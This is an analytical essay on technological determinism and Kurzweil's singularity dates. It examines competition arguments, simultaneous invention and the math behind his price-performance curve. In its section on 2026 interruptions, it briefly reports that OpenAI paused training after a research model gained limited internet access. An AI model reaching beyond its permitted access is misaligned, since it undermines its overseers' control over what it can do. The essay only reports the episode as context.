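# Technological determinism and predicted dates in transhumanist forecasting

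## What was predicted, and what "determined" can mean

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. Many transhumanist writers describe what technology might do, and a smaller number predict what it will do and in which year. Their best-known forecast is the singularity, a period of technological change so fast that it would transform human life.

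Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, has done more than anyone else to attach a year to that forecast. According to MIT News's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, he built a system that recognised printed text in any font and read it aloud, developed music synthesizers and later worked on natural language at Google. His books about the future of computing include *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024).

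Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and the singularity to arrive in 2045. His 2005 book gives both years, according to the summary in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, and his 2024 book keeps them. In *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he told Science Friday that the 2029 prediction goes back to 1999, and that human-level AI would probably come sooner than 2029. By human level he means that a computer "can do anything a human can do", which is one of several definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He also ties the 2029 date to the Turing test, which a machine passes if people conversing with it take it for a human. In September 2026 the Hungarian news site ma.hu reported that he still held to both dates. He also said in the MIT lecture that by about 2032 medicine will give back a full year of life expectancy for each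 year that passes, a threshold known as longevity escape velocity.

Kurzweil has described what will happen in 2045 in more than one way. In a question-and-answer text on the 2005 book, he wrote that the nonbiological intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. In the 2025 lecture, he spoke of people merging with AI and expanding their own intelligence a millionfold. Both could happen in the same year, but they are different events, and checking the forecast would require different evidence for each.

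### Three meanings of "singularity"

Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of "singularity" from the literature, including the moment when progress stops speeding up and starts to slow down. Most of the discussion concerns three meanings, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

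One meaning of "the singularity" is accelerating change. Technology helps people make better technology, so each period brings more change than the last, and people who judge by their own lifetimes underestimate what is coming. The strong form of this view adds that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can "predict with fair precision" when a given technology will arrive.

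On another, it is an intelligence explosion. The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument in the 1960s. Suppose a machine surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. The argument describes what happens once such a machine exists, but not when it will exist. Good said only that it was more probable than not within the twentieth century. Recent versions of the idea are more detailed, but the starting year still has to come from a separate estimate. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback through software, through chip technology and through chip production, and orders them by delay, because training a new model takes less time than building a new factory. This ordering indicates how fast each loop might run once AI is driving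 it.

In the remaining meaning, the singularity is a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, described it as a point where "our models must be discarded". Yudkowsky argues that anyone who could predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue would have to play as well as Deep Blue, and that by the same logic nobody can predict what a superhuman intelligence would do. This reasoning rules out forecasts about life after the singularity but gives no date for its arrival. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, did name a window for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, but he based it largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which is an argument from the accelerating-change view.

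Accelerating change is thus the only one of the three that lends itself to predicting a date. Kurzweil draws on all three, but he gets the year 2045 from the curves of accelerating change. In his text on the 2005 book, he describes machines redesigning themselves in ever shorter cycles, progress too fast for unenhanced people to follow, and an event horizon like that of a black hole. He insists in both the 2001 essay discussed below and the 2024 book that rates of change stay finite, and in the later book he calls the term "singularity" a metaphor.

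The mixture matters because, as Yudkowsky points out, the modest versions of the three views support one another but the strong versions conflict. Anyone who extends today's hardware trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI assumes that the AI will not speed up the trend and that the world can still be forecast after that point. The sixteen years between Kurzweil's dates for human-level AI and the singularity fall in this period. Someone who believes in a runaway explosion would expect a much shorter gap.

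### Moore's law and price-performance

These forecasts often use two measures of computing progress that are easy to confuse. Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Price-performance is how much computation a fixed sum of money buys, for example calculations per second per $1,000. If a manufacturer halves the price of a chip and changes nothing else, price-performance doubles but the transistor count stays the same.

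Kurzweil bases his dates on price-performance. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the essay that sets out his general theory, plots the computing speed that $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers. The series starts with the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census and runs through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to the integrated circuits that Moore described. Kurzweil called Moore's law "just one of these paradigms" in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009). In his view, the trend behind his dates would therefore continue after the end of Moore's law, which the 2001 essay expected no later than 2019.

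### Four claims that travel together

"The singularity is coming in 2045" sounds like a single assertion. Readers commonly hear four in it:

- The event will happen, sooner or later.
- It will happen whatever people choose.
- Its date can be known, to within some stated margin.
- Its effects on society follow from the technology.

An event is inevitable if it is bound to happen, even if when and how remain open. It is datable if people can predict when it will happen. Technological determinism combines two claims, neither of which involves dates. The first is that technology develops largely by its own logic rather than by human choice, and the second is that technology shapes society more than society shapes it.

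Some of the four imply others. If an event will happen whatever people choose, then it will happen, and anyone who knows that an event will happen in 2045 knows that it will happen. The reverse inferences do not hold, and ordinary cases show why.

Talk of destiny tends to evoke something like a solar eclipse, which astronomers can predict to the minute decades ahead and which no human decision will change. But their calculations do not cover an eclipse's effects on society, which have ranged from panic to tourism in different centuries.

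A large earthquake on an active fault is close to certain over a long enough period, because strain builds up as the plates move. Human decisions have almost no influence on whether it happens, though what people build heavily affects how many it kills. Yet seismologists cannot predict the year. They can estimate a probability for the next few decades, which helps in writing building codes but not in planning an evacuation. An event can therefore be nearly inevitable, and beyond anyone's control, without being datable.

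The date of the Olympic Games, by contrast, is predictable because people chose it. The next Summer Games are due to open in Los Angeles in July 2028, and the date is reliable because many people have agreed to it and are spending money to meet it. They could also change it. War cancelled the Games of 1916, 1940 and 1944, and the organisers of Tokyo 2020 held them a year late because of the pandemic. Being able to predict when an event will happen is therefore not evidence that it is outside human control.

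No one can predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but the half-life, the time in which half of a large sample decays, is a precise quantity. The sample's behavior is predictable because it contains so many atoms. Out of N atoms, about N/2 will decay in one half-life, with a typical scatter of √N/2. For a million atoms, that is 500,000 give or take 500, an error of 0.1%, while a single atom has an even chance of decaying in that time. Technological progress may likewise be regular overall even if nobody can foresee individual inventions, so their unpredictability is a poor objection to a trend. But the calculation for decay works because the atoms are numerous, alike and independent of one another, and it predicts when half the sample will have decayed, not when a particular atom will. A forecaster who uses the analogy has to show that research projects add up in a similar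 way, and that the arrival of the first human-level AI is more like the halving of the sample than the decay of a single atom.

In his essay, Vinge accepts some of these claims without accepting the others. He writes that "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because automation brings such economic and military advantages that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. But he also allows that "maybe it won't happen at all". Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers assumed. If so, the hardware of 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and progress might level off before any machine woke up. And although he thinks nobody can prevent a feasible singularity, he writes that "we are the initiators", with some freedom to set its starting conditions.

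Other writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, hold a weaker version of the forecast. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) report that Bostrom makes the outcome depend on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically feasible. He thinks each condition is likely, but not guaranteed. Fisher and Severini contrast this with the "strong" position of Vinge and Kurzweil, who treat a radical transformation as inevitable.

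### Where Kurzweil's statements fall

The 2001 essay includes statements of all four kinds, most of them qualified. It already contains the reasoning behind the later books, though it does not mention 2029 or 2045.

Kurzweil asserts outright that the event will happen. He writes of "the inevitable emergence of computers that match and ultimately vastly exceed" the human brain, and calls nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, the "inevitable end result" of the trend towards making things smaller. Fisher and Severini stress the language of destiny in his work. Kurzweil does use the word in the essay, but adds that it describes the outcome and is not his reason for predicting it. He bases the prediction on economics, citing millions of small advances that each pay for themselves.

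He writes that to stop the progression, "we would have to repeal capitalism" and all economic competition. In his account, the machines arrive because firms keep choosing to build slightly more intelligent products for profit, as his own speech-recognition company did. He argues that banning a whole field would drive the work underground and leave the expertise with the least responsible people. But he supports "fine grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up specific dangerous designs. For example, under one proposed guideline, nanotechnologists would agree not to build devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment. People therefore have a say over particular designs and safeguards, in his view, but very little over the general direction.

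His confidence about dates rests on an argument that resembles the one from half-lives. Every point on his graphs represents "an intense human drama of innovation and competition", and he finds it remarkable that such chaotic processes yield "smooth and predictable exponential trends". From those trends, he predicts that $1,000 will buy as much computation as he estimates a human brain performs by around 2023. The essay explicitly says that such hardware is necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence, so predicting when that intelligence will arrive requires a further argument about software.

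Kurzweil writes that the singularity "will transform all aspects of our lives", including the social, sexual and economic. He treats the scale of the change as settled, but not whether it will go well. He expects constructive uses of technology to outweigh destructive ones, though he describes technology as a double-edged sword, warns of engineered pathogens and runaway self-replicating machines, and writes that the story of the century "has not yet been written". He kept to this position in the 2025 lecture at MIT, where he restated the 2045 date and said of AI's dangers, "We are not doomed to fail to control any of these risks."

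## Whether technology follows a fixed course

Kurzweil expects human-level machines to arrive because firms will keep paying for small improvements. His prediction rests on a more general claim that technology takes one course and societies follow it. Scholars have argued over that claim for decades, partly because they use the word "determinism" to mean different things.

### Versions of determinism

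The modern debate starts from *Do Machines Make History?*, in which the economist Heilbroner (1967) took up Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. Heilbroner split the remark into two questions: whether technologies must come in a fixed order, and whether a given technology imposes a given kind of society.

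Robert Heilbroner thought that technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance", so that no society could reach hydroelectric power before it had mastered the steam-mill. His evidence was that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, that technology moves in small steps (nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700), and that scientists can say roughly what technology will be able to do in 25 or 50 years, though they cannot draw up timetables. He admitted that this fell short of proof and added two constraints that might explain the pattern. People cannot build what they do not understand, and they cannot build what their workshops cannot make. Hero of Alexandria had a steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy. James Watt and Matthew Boulton needed large iron cylinders that fitted their pistons. Making them required a metalworking industry,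 which required accumulated capital.

Heilbroner made weaker claims about technology's effect on society. A steam-mill needs workers who come to the factory at set hours and managers who coordinate them, but not capitalists, since the Soviet Union ran similar machinery without them. He also listed ways society affects technology. For example, French and British manufacturers tried interchangeable parts before the Americans did, but the system took hold only in the United States, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. He settled for what the philosopher William James called "soft determinism".

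Heilbroner's constraints explain why an invention cannot come early, but not why it must come at all. They also allow more than a single avenue of development. For example, if there are two lines of five inventions each, and every invention depends only on the one before it in its own line, the ten can appear in 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 different orders.

In a chapter of Smith's *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), the political scientist Bruce Bimber sorted uses of the term "technological determinism" into three kinds. In normative accounts, a society comes to judge everything by efficiency and output, and technology seems to run by itself because people have stopped applying other standards. In accounts based on unintended consequences, inventions have effects nobody foresaw. In nomological accounts, from the Greek word for law, the laws of nature and the present state of technology permit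 only one next step, to which society must adapt. Bimber thought that only nomological accounts counted as technological determinism. A society that judges everything by efficiency could adopt other standards, and unforeseen effects show that people are ignorant of the future, not that the future is fixed.

Few people hold a view that strict. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist now at Google DeepMind, complained in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that scholars mostly used the term to dismiss one another. He treats determinism as a family of claims that put more weight than usual on technology's independence from human wishes, its power to shape society, or both. Someone might accept one of these ideas without the other, believing that physicists would have discovered nuclear fission under any government, but that governments decide what fission does to the world.

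### How competition could fix the course

Dafoe's main contribution is a mechanism, which he calls military-economic adaptationism. It explains how technology could follow a fixed course even though people make every decision along the way:

1. Societies adopt different technologies and institutions, for all sorts of reasons.
2. Some of these choices bring more wealth or military power than others.
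3. Societies compete, and the stronger ones can conquer the weaker, outproduce them or dictate terms to them.
4. A society that has declined a useful technology therefore either loses its independence or adopts the technology to keep it.
5. After enough rounds, the surviving societies have similar technologies, whatever their members would have preferred.

Japan illustrates this mechanism well. The Tokugawa shoguns restricted foreign contact and did little to improve firearms for more than two centuries, and they suffered little for it while no stronger power challenged them. In 1853 an American squadron with steam warships entered Edo Bay and demanded access to Japanese ports. The shogunate fell in 1868, and within a few decades the new government had built railways, a conscript army and a modern navy. The case also shows how long a society can put off technological change where competition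 is weak. The mechanism favours whatever makes a society powerful, which need not make its members better off.

Vinge used similar reasoning in his case against bans on automation, and he extended it from whether people will build superhuman machines to what kind they will build. He thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous designs. This conclusion is bleaker than his argument requires, because it assumes that safety always reduces capability, and a machine that its owners cannot trust is also less useful to them.

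In *The Future of Humanity*, Nick Bostrom (2009) proposes a "technological completion conjecture" that does not rely on rivalry. Under this conjecture, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" unless research and development effectively cease. He reasons that neglect only delays a capability. If nobody funds the direct route to it, researchers may reach it indirectly, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

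According to Bostrom, the conjecture could be false if a capability is physically possible but too difficult to reach even after an indefinitely long effort, or if people could develop it but never do. The conjecture doesn't specify, among other things, the order in which capabilities arrive or whether anyone uses them. Bostrom allows that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or not at all. Because the conjecture has no deadline, it cannot support a predicted date, and a capability that is still missing after a thousand years does not count against it.

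### Smooth curves and the people who paid for them

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, writes that proving technology follows a fixed course would require rerunning history to see whether the same inventions return in roughly the same order. Since nobody can do this, his *Progression of the Inevitable* looks for other evidence, including trends that hold steady despite attempts to shift them.

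Computing is the usual example of a technology said to follow a fixed course. Kurzweil's price-performance curve shows no obvious break during the two world wars or the Great Depression. The argument is that if events of that size did not change the trend, human decisions cannot determine it.

Delays of a few years could easily go unnoticed on a logarithmic chart of price-performance. If price-performance doubles every two years, a two-year delay puts a machine a factor of two below the trend line. On a chart that covers fifteen powers of ten, that gap is 2% of the height.

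Wars and slumps are also a poor test, because they did not stop people from paying for computers. The US Army funded ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables. British codebreakers commissioned Colossus. During the Depression, the Social Security Act of 1935 brought IBM a large government contract for punched-card machines. A proper test would measure what happens to the trend when the effort behind it stops growing.

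Economists have come close to measuring this. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If technology advanced under its own power, a constant number of researchers should be able to sustain a constant rate of growth. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) found that chip density kept doubling about every two years, a growth rate of some 35% a year, but that each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The 2017 working-paper version estimated that research productivity for chips fell by about 6.8% a year.

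By the same formula, a workforce of the early-1970s size, working at the later level of productivity, would need about 36 years for each doubling instead of two, or 18 times as long. This figure somewhat exaggerates how much a frozen workforce would have slowed progress, since fewer researchers would have used up fewer of the easy ideas. Research productivity has fallen outside the chip industry too. The working paper reports that it fell by about 5% a year for seed yields. Across the whole US economy, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

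The smooth curve therefore depended on a long series of decisions to hire more people, some of which firms made to keep up with the curve. A determinist can reasonably answer that each doubling was worth more than it cost, so somebody was always going to pay for it, and the hiring was as predictable as the chips. That may be right, but it is now a claim about incentives rather than technology's own logic, and it depends on the argument from competition.

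### Simultaneous invention

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 such cases and concluded that inventions are inevitable once their preconditions are in place. The sociologist Robert Merton had 261 examples by 1961, according to (Roughly) Daily (2025), and noticed that scholars had repeatedly and independently arrived at the idea of multiple discovery since the early nineteenth century.

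These cases do show that single inventors are rarely indispensable. If Bell had taken up another trade, people would still have had telephones. But Merton's own conclusion is more conditional than others make it. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he calls discoveries "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers have turned their attention to the problem. A social need can attract that attention. Hall and Héroult could draw on the same chemistry and hope to supply the same market, so we can infer little from their coincidence about a society that did not want cheap aluminium.

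A list of independent discoveries also cannot show how common they are, because nobody lists the inventions that only one person made or that everyone missed. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy reviewed attempts to estimate the rate and found that independent discovery is fairly common for ideas that people know will be big and less common for others. We would expect this pattern if independent discovery depends partly on how much attention an idea gets.

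Even a high rate of multiple discovery would be weaker evidence that technology follows a fixed course than it seems, because chance alone can produce one. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared researchers to a thousand blindfolded people who each reach at random for one of a thousand apples on a tree. The number of hands on an apple follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, so the chance that exactly k hands land on it is e⁻¹/k!. About 368 apples get no hand, 368 get one and 264 get two or more. Multiple discoveries therefore make up 42% of the picked apples, even though more than a third of all the apples stay on the tree.

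The leftover apples can still be picked later, and fewer than 1% remain if the same crowd comes back for five rounds. The order of picking is random, so the model fits Heilbroner's single avenue less well than Bostrom's conjecture that people will get to everything in the end. The model also assumes that the crowd keeps coming back.

Societies that had no contact with one another provide a stronger test. People in several parts of the world developed farming, writing and cities independently. But Mesoamericans put wheels on small figures and never on carts. The common explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals. Drago doubts this in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay discussed next, because people can push a wheelbarrow without an animal, and because the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the llamas' backs. Whatever the reason, Mesoamericans had the wheel for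 centuries without putting it to practical use. Convergence seems strong for broad solutions such as farming, but much weaker for particular machines.

### "The future of AI is already written"

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up whose stated aim is to automate the whole economy, make the most forceful recent case that technology follows a fixed course. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can only delay. It argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever people choose.

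They cite simultaneous invention, the parallels between the Aztecs and the Spanish, and a case from AI. By their estimate, the computing power needed to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. They then argue that restraint works only where a good substitute exists. Countries could limit nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but states built nuclear weapons because those had no substitute. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. The US government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within about five years. They expect AI that replaces workers to be far more productive than AI that assists them, and conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

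Mechanize benefits commercially if talented people believe this conclusion, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Fortune reported that the founders came from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and that the launch drew angry responses, including one from the head of the campaign group PauseAI US. None of this makes the argument wrong. Drago emphasizes the firm's interest, and he argues that if the outcome were certain, Mechanize would not need to persuade anyone to work on it. (He has a stake as well, as the co-founder of another start-up, Workshop Labs, and an advocate of AI that assists workers.) His argument is weaker than it sounds, because a firm can believe without contradiction that automation is coming anyway and still want to be the one that sells it.

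Drago's other objections are better. He notes that the essay begins with technologies in general but ends with the much smaller set that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". He also objects that its claim cannot be refuted, because if a society does without a technology, the determinist can always reply that the technology was not decisive. Finally, he points out that people change the order in which technologies develop. Governments and investors paid for solar and wind power for years before either could compete with fossil fuels. Supporting a safer technology so that it arrives before a more dangerous one, or in time to replace it, is called differential technological development.

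That last objection seriously weakens the claim about order. Barnett and colleagues concede that people can delay a technology. But if people can delay some technologies and not others, they can change the sequence, and "roughly the same order" can hold only very loosely. The example of renewables does not show that people can permanently forgo something as useful as fossil fuel was, because nobody did.

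Testing the claim on a technology whose advantage everyone recognised beforehand, such as nuclear weapons, avoids the charge that it is irrefutable. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine have them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Germany and Japan have had the technical ability for decades and have not built any, though the United States has guaranteed to defend both. Nobody prevented the invention of nuclear weapons, but treaties, alliances and pressure have kept most states from acquiring them, and competition has not eliminated the states that abstained.

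Limiting a technology's adoption provides most of the protection people need when the harm comes from widespread use. But if a single builder is enough to cause the harm, as in Vinge's scenario, limiting adoption after the first success is too late.

### Social construction and lock-in

Sociologists have attacked determinism by studying how particular machines got their form. In 1984 Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker published a study of the bicycle that became the model for this approach, called the social construction of technology. Athletic young men of the 1870s liked the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and took nerve to ride, while many women and older men objected that it threw its rider over the handlebars. Pinch and Bijker argue that there was no neutral answer to whether the machine worked, because each group wanted something different from it.

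The air-filled tyre had a similar history. Its makers offered it as a cure for vibration, and racing cyclists, who did not mind vibration, laughed at it until riders on air tyres began to win races. Racers then wanted the tyre for speed, while other cyclists wanted it for comfort. The argument over the bicycle's design died down, a process Pinch and Bijker call closure. The low-wheeled "safety" bicycle became the standard, and later generations saw it as the obvious design.

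The study explains why people ended up with this design of bicycle, but it barely addresses whether they might have had no bicycles at all. Racers accepted the tyre because it was faster.

Chance and commercial power can have lasting effects too. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* gives the example of household refrigerators, which could have run on gas. It attributes the electric model's success to power companies' influence over consumers. Once factories, repairers and kitchens have adapted to one design, a rival has to be much better to displace it, an effect economists call path dependence.

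A simple model shows how a steady trend can mislead. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. After a few hundred draws the share of red balls hardly moves, but across many runs it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. Someone who saw only one run might mistake the stable share for a law. We can observe only one run of history, so a steady trend alone cannot show that things had to go that way.

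### Technologies that people refused or slowed

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, borrows the military historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it. Jedlička grants that determinists are right to stress hard physical limits, but complains that they tend to leave out the resistance that a technology provokes. People often cite human reproductive cloning, supersonic airliners and nuclear power as evidence that such resistance can succeed, though the histories of these technologies differ a good deal.

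Human cloning comes closest to being a technology that societies have refused to use. Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep from an adult cell in 1996, and Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Many countries ban the cloning of human babies, and there is no credible evidence that anyone has done it. Barnett and colleagues call cloning an apparent counterexample, but reply that it would take many decades to give a country any advantage and that only about one generation has passed.

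Thirty years without a human clone is evidence against strong pressure to clone people, but it is compatible with weak pressure. If there had been a 10% chance each year that someone would make a clone, the probability of thirty years without one would have been 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. At 2% a year, it would have been 55%. The claim that someone will clone a person sooner or later depends on the pressure persisting. If the yearly chance stays at 2%, a human clone is almost certain within a few centuries. If it starts at 2% and halves every decade, the odds are about two to one that nobody ever makes one.

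Supersonic airliners failed mainly for commercial reasons. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, so nobody stopped the technology itself. But it burned a lot of fuel for about a hundred seats, and only two airlines bought it. Politics further shrank the market. The US Congress cut off money for an American rival in 1971, and in 1973 the US aviation regulator banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. In June 2025 a presidential order told the regulator to lift that ban, and companies are again trying to build such aircraft, so this looks like a long delay.

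Countries with access to the same physics have made different decisions about nuclear power. Italy shut its reactors after a referendum in 1987 and Germany closed its last three in 2023, while France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear plants and China keeps building more. In the United States, construction slowed mainly because plants became so expensive, but part of that expense came from safety rules, which are political decisions. Unprofitability and deliberate choice are therefore not always separate explanations for why a technology stalls.

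These cases refute the idea that people promptly build and use whatever is possible. They are much weaker evidence against the argument from competition, because none of the three offered a country a large and rapid advantage that it could not get otherwise.

### Two interruptions in 2026

Advanced AI may offer such an advantage, yet in 2026 the US government and OpenAI each temporarily interrupted its use or development. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

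Both were changes of timing, since the same models returned to the market and the same company resumed training. A change of direction would mean that developers gave up some capability or built a different kind of system. OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access, but that changes how it works more than its goal.

The two episodes show that a government department or a single company can stop part of this technology at short notice. A determinist could describe them as barriers in the stream, but neither the Commerce Department nor OpenAI was trying to end the work, so the fact that it resumed does not show that a longer halt would have failed. Keeping the technology stopped would be harder, since OpenAI's pause did not bind its rivals, and a halt lasting years would need their agreement or a law that covered them all.

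### Why both sides can be right

Dafoe argues that determinists and constructivists can both be right under different conditions, mainly because they tend to work at different scales. Over a few years and within one industry, the development of a technology involves many disputes, accidents and decisions that could have gone the other way, but most of the resulting differences disappear over centuries and across many competing societies. Pinch and Bijker can be right about the tyre while Heilbroner is right that nobody could have built a nuclear power station before mastering electricity. Dafoe places both views within a more general theory, sociotechnical selectionism, in which people try many arrangements and some survive. Competition between states is one way of selecting among these arrangements, and where it is intense, it produces the deterministic pattern.

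Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose location may be unpredictable an hour after she sets out, even though we can predict that she will have arrived after five. The comparison works as long as nothing on the way can change the destination. A nuclear war would change it. If Vinge is right that people can set the starting conditions for superhuman AI, decisions that look like details at the time would change it too.

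Scale also affects what a determinist can say about a particular year. A delay of thirty years matters little in a history of technology that covers millennia, but it would move Kurzweil's singularity from 2045 to 2075. Someone could accept everything Dafoe says about competition and still have no reason to think one of those years more likely than the other.

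## How Kurzweil arrives at 2029 and 2045

To arrive at particular years, Kurzweil needs four premises:

1. The amount of computing that a fixed sum buys grows at a rate that itself rises exponentially.
2. A human brain performs about 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.
3. Once cheap hardware matches the brain, software of human ability follows within a few years.
4. Technology in general speeds up along with computing.

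The first two, the only ones with formulas behind them, give a date of around 2023 for brain-level hardware at $1,000. The third leads to human-level AI in 2029. The fourth, together with a decision about how much change counts as a singularity, leads to 2045.

### The law of accelerating returns

The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, progress at an exponentially rising rate. He gives two reasons for it. First, engineers use each generation of tools to build the next, as when they design new chips on computers that contain the old ones. Second, as a technology gets cheaper, people spend more on it, which pays for further improvement. He argues that the first process produces exponential growth and the second makes the growth rate itself grow, a pattern called double exponential growth. By his count, computing per dollar doubled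 every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

His 2001 essay turns the two loops into a small model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to power:

V = C₁W

dW/dt = C₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = kW, where k = C₁C₂. Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so W = W₀e^(kt), and V rises at the same rate. For the second loop, Kurzweil lets spending on computers grow exponentially too, at some rate a, and makes the growth of knowledge depend on spending times power:

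dW/dt = k·e^(at)·W

W = W₀·exp[(k/a)(e^(at) − 1)]

This is a true double exponential, because the growth rate at time t is k·e^(at).

The essay prints a different solution, V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), and Kurzweil calls it a double exponential. It isn't one. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the expression equals Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²), and its growth rate rises only in a straight line. The slip does not affect his dates, because he took them from another formula, which he fitted to the machines of the twentieth century and which does have the right form:

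calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For the year 2000 the exponent is 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4, so $1,000 buys about 2.5 × 10⁹ calculations per second. The curve passes 2 × 10¹⁶ between 2023 and 2024 and reaches about 10¹⁷ in 2026. It also reproduces the essay's other dates: the computing power of one human brain for one cent around 2037, and that of the whole human race for $1,000 around 2049 and for one cent around 2059.

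But the fit does not support the explanation. In the model, a is the growth rate of spending on computers. The matching number in the fitted formula is ln(3.4)/100, or about 1.2% a year, and spending grew far faster than that. AI Impacts reports that Kurzweil, in his 2005 book, expected spending to rise from $100 billion a year to $1 trillion by 2030, which is nearly 10% a year. If the model used that rate and started from the formula's growth rate for 2000, $1,000 would have bought 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2013, far more than it actually did. His historical curve does bend upwards, but the spending loop cannot be working as the model describes.

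Kurzweil also assumes that knowledge, W, grows at a rate exactly proportional to the amount that already exists. A more general equation is dW/dt = kW^p, which gives his exponential when p = 1. If p = ½, knowledge eventually grows only as the square of time, and if p is above 1, it becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative on the grounds that independent innovations multiply one another's effects. But Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling of chip density came to need many more researchers, which suggests that p could be below 1. Kurzweil offers no measurement of p, although the shape of the whole future curve depends on it.

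### What $1,000 has bought since

Kurzweil's later figures can be used to check his 2001 formula. *The Singularity is Nearer* says that computing per dollar has grown about 11,200-fold since 2005, after inflation. If that covers the years to 2023, where the book's chart ends, computing per dollar doubled 13.5 times, or once every sixteen months. The formula implies a gain of about 220,000-fold over the same years, roughly twenty times as much.

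The book also gives a gain of 1.6 trillion-fold since 1959, which implies that the doubling time before 2005 averaged about twenty months. So growth has sped up somewhat, but much less than the formula requires. In 2001 Kurzweil emphasized that his data did not form a straight line on a logarithmic chart. In 2024 he described the new chart as a roughly straight line, which is how ordinary exponential growth looks, but he did not change his predicted dates.

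Other measurements show slower growth still. In *Trends in GPU price-performance*, a study for Epoch AI, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022) examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that computing power per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. Part of the difference is probably because Kurzweil plots the best price-performance anyone achieved, so a switch to cheaper specialised hardware counts as growth.

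The definition of a calculation matters a good deal here. For the years from 2000 on, Kurzweil assumed neural network calculations, in which the machine multiplies a signal by the strength of a connection and adds the result to a total. He estimated that these were at least 100 times cheaper than conventional arithmetic. *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* used the same unit for a specialised neural computer, the Ricoh RN100, which handled 128 million connections a second, making it about 150 million times slower than Kurzweil's figure for the brain.

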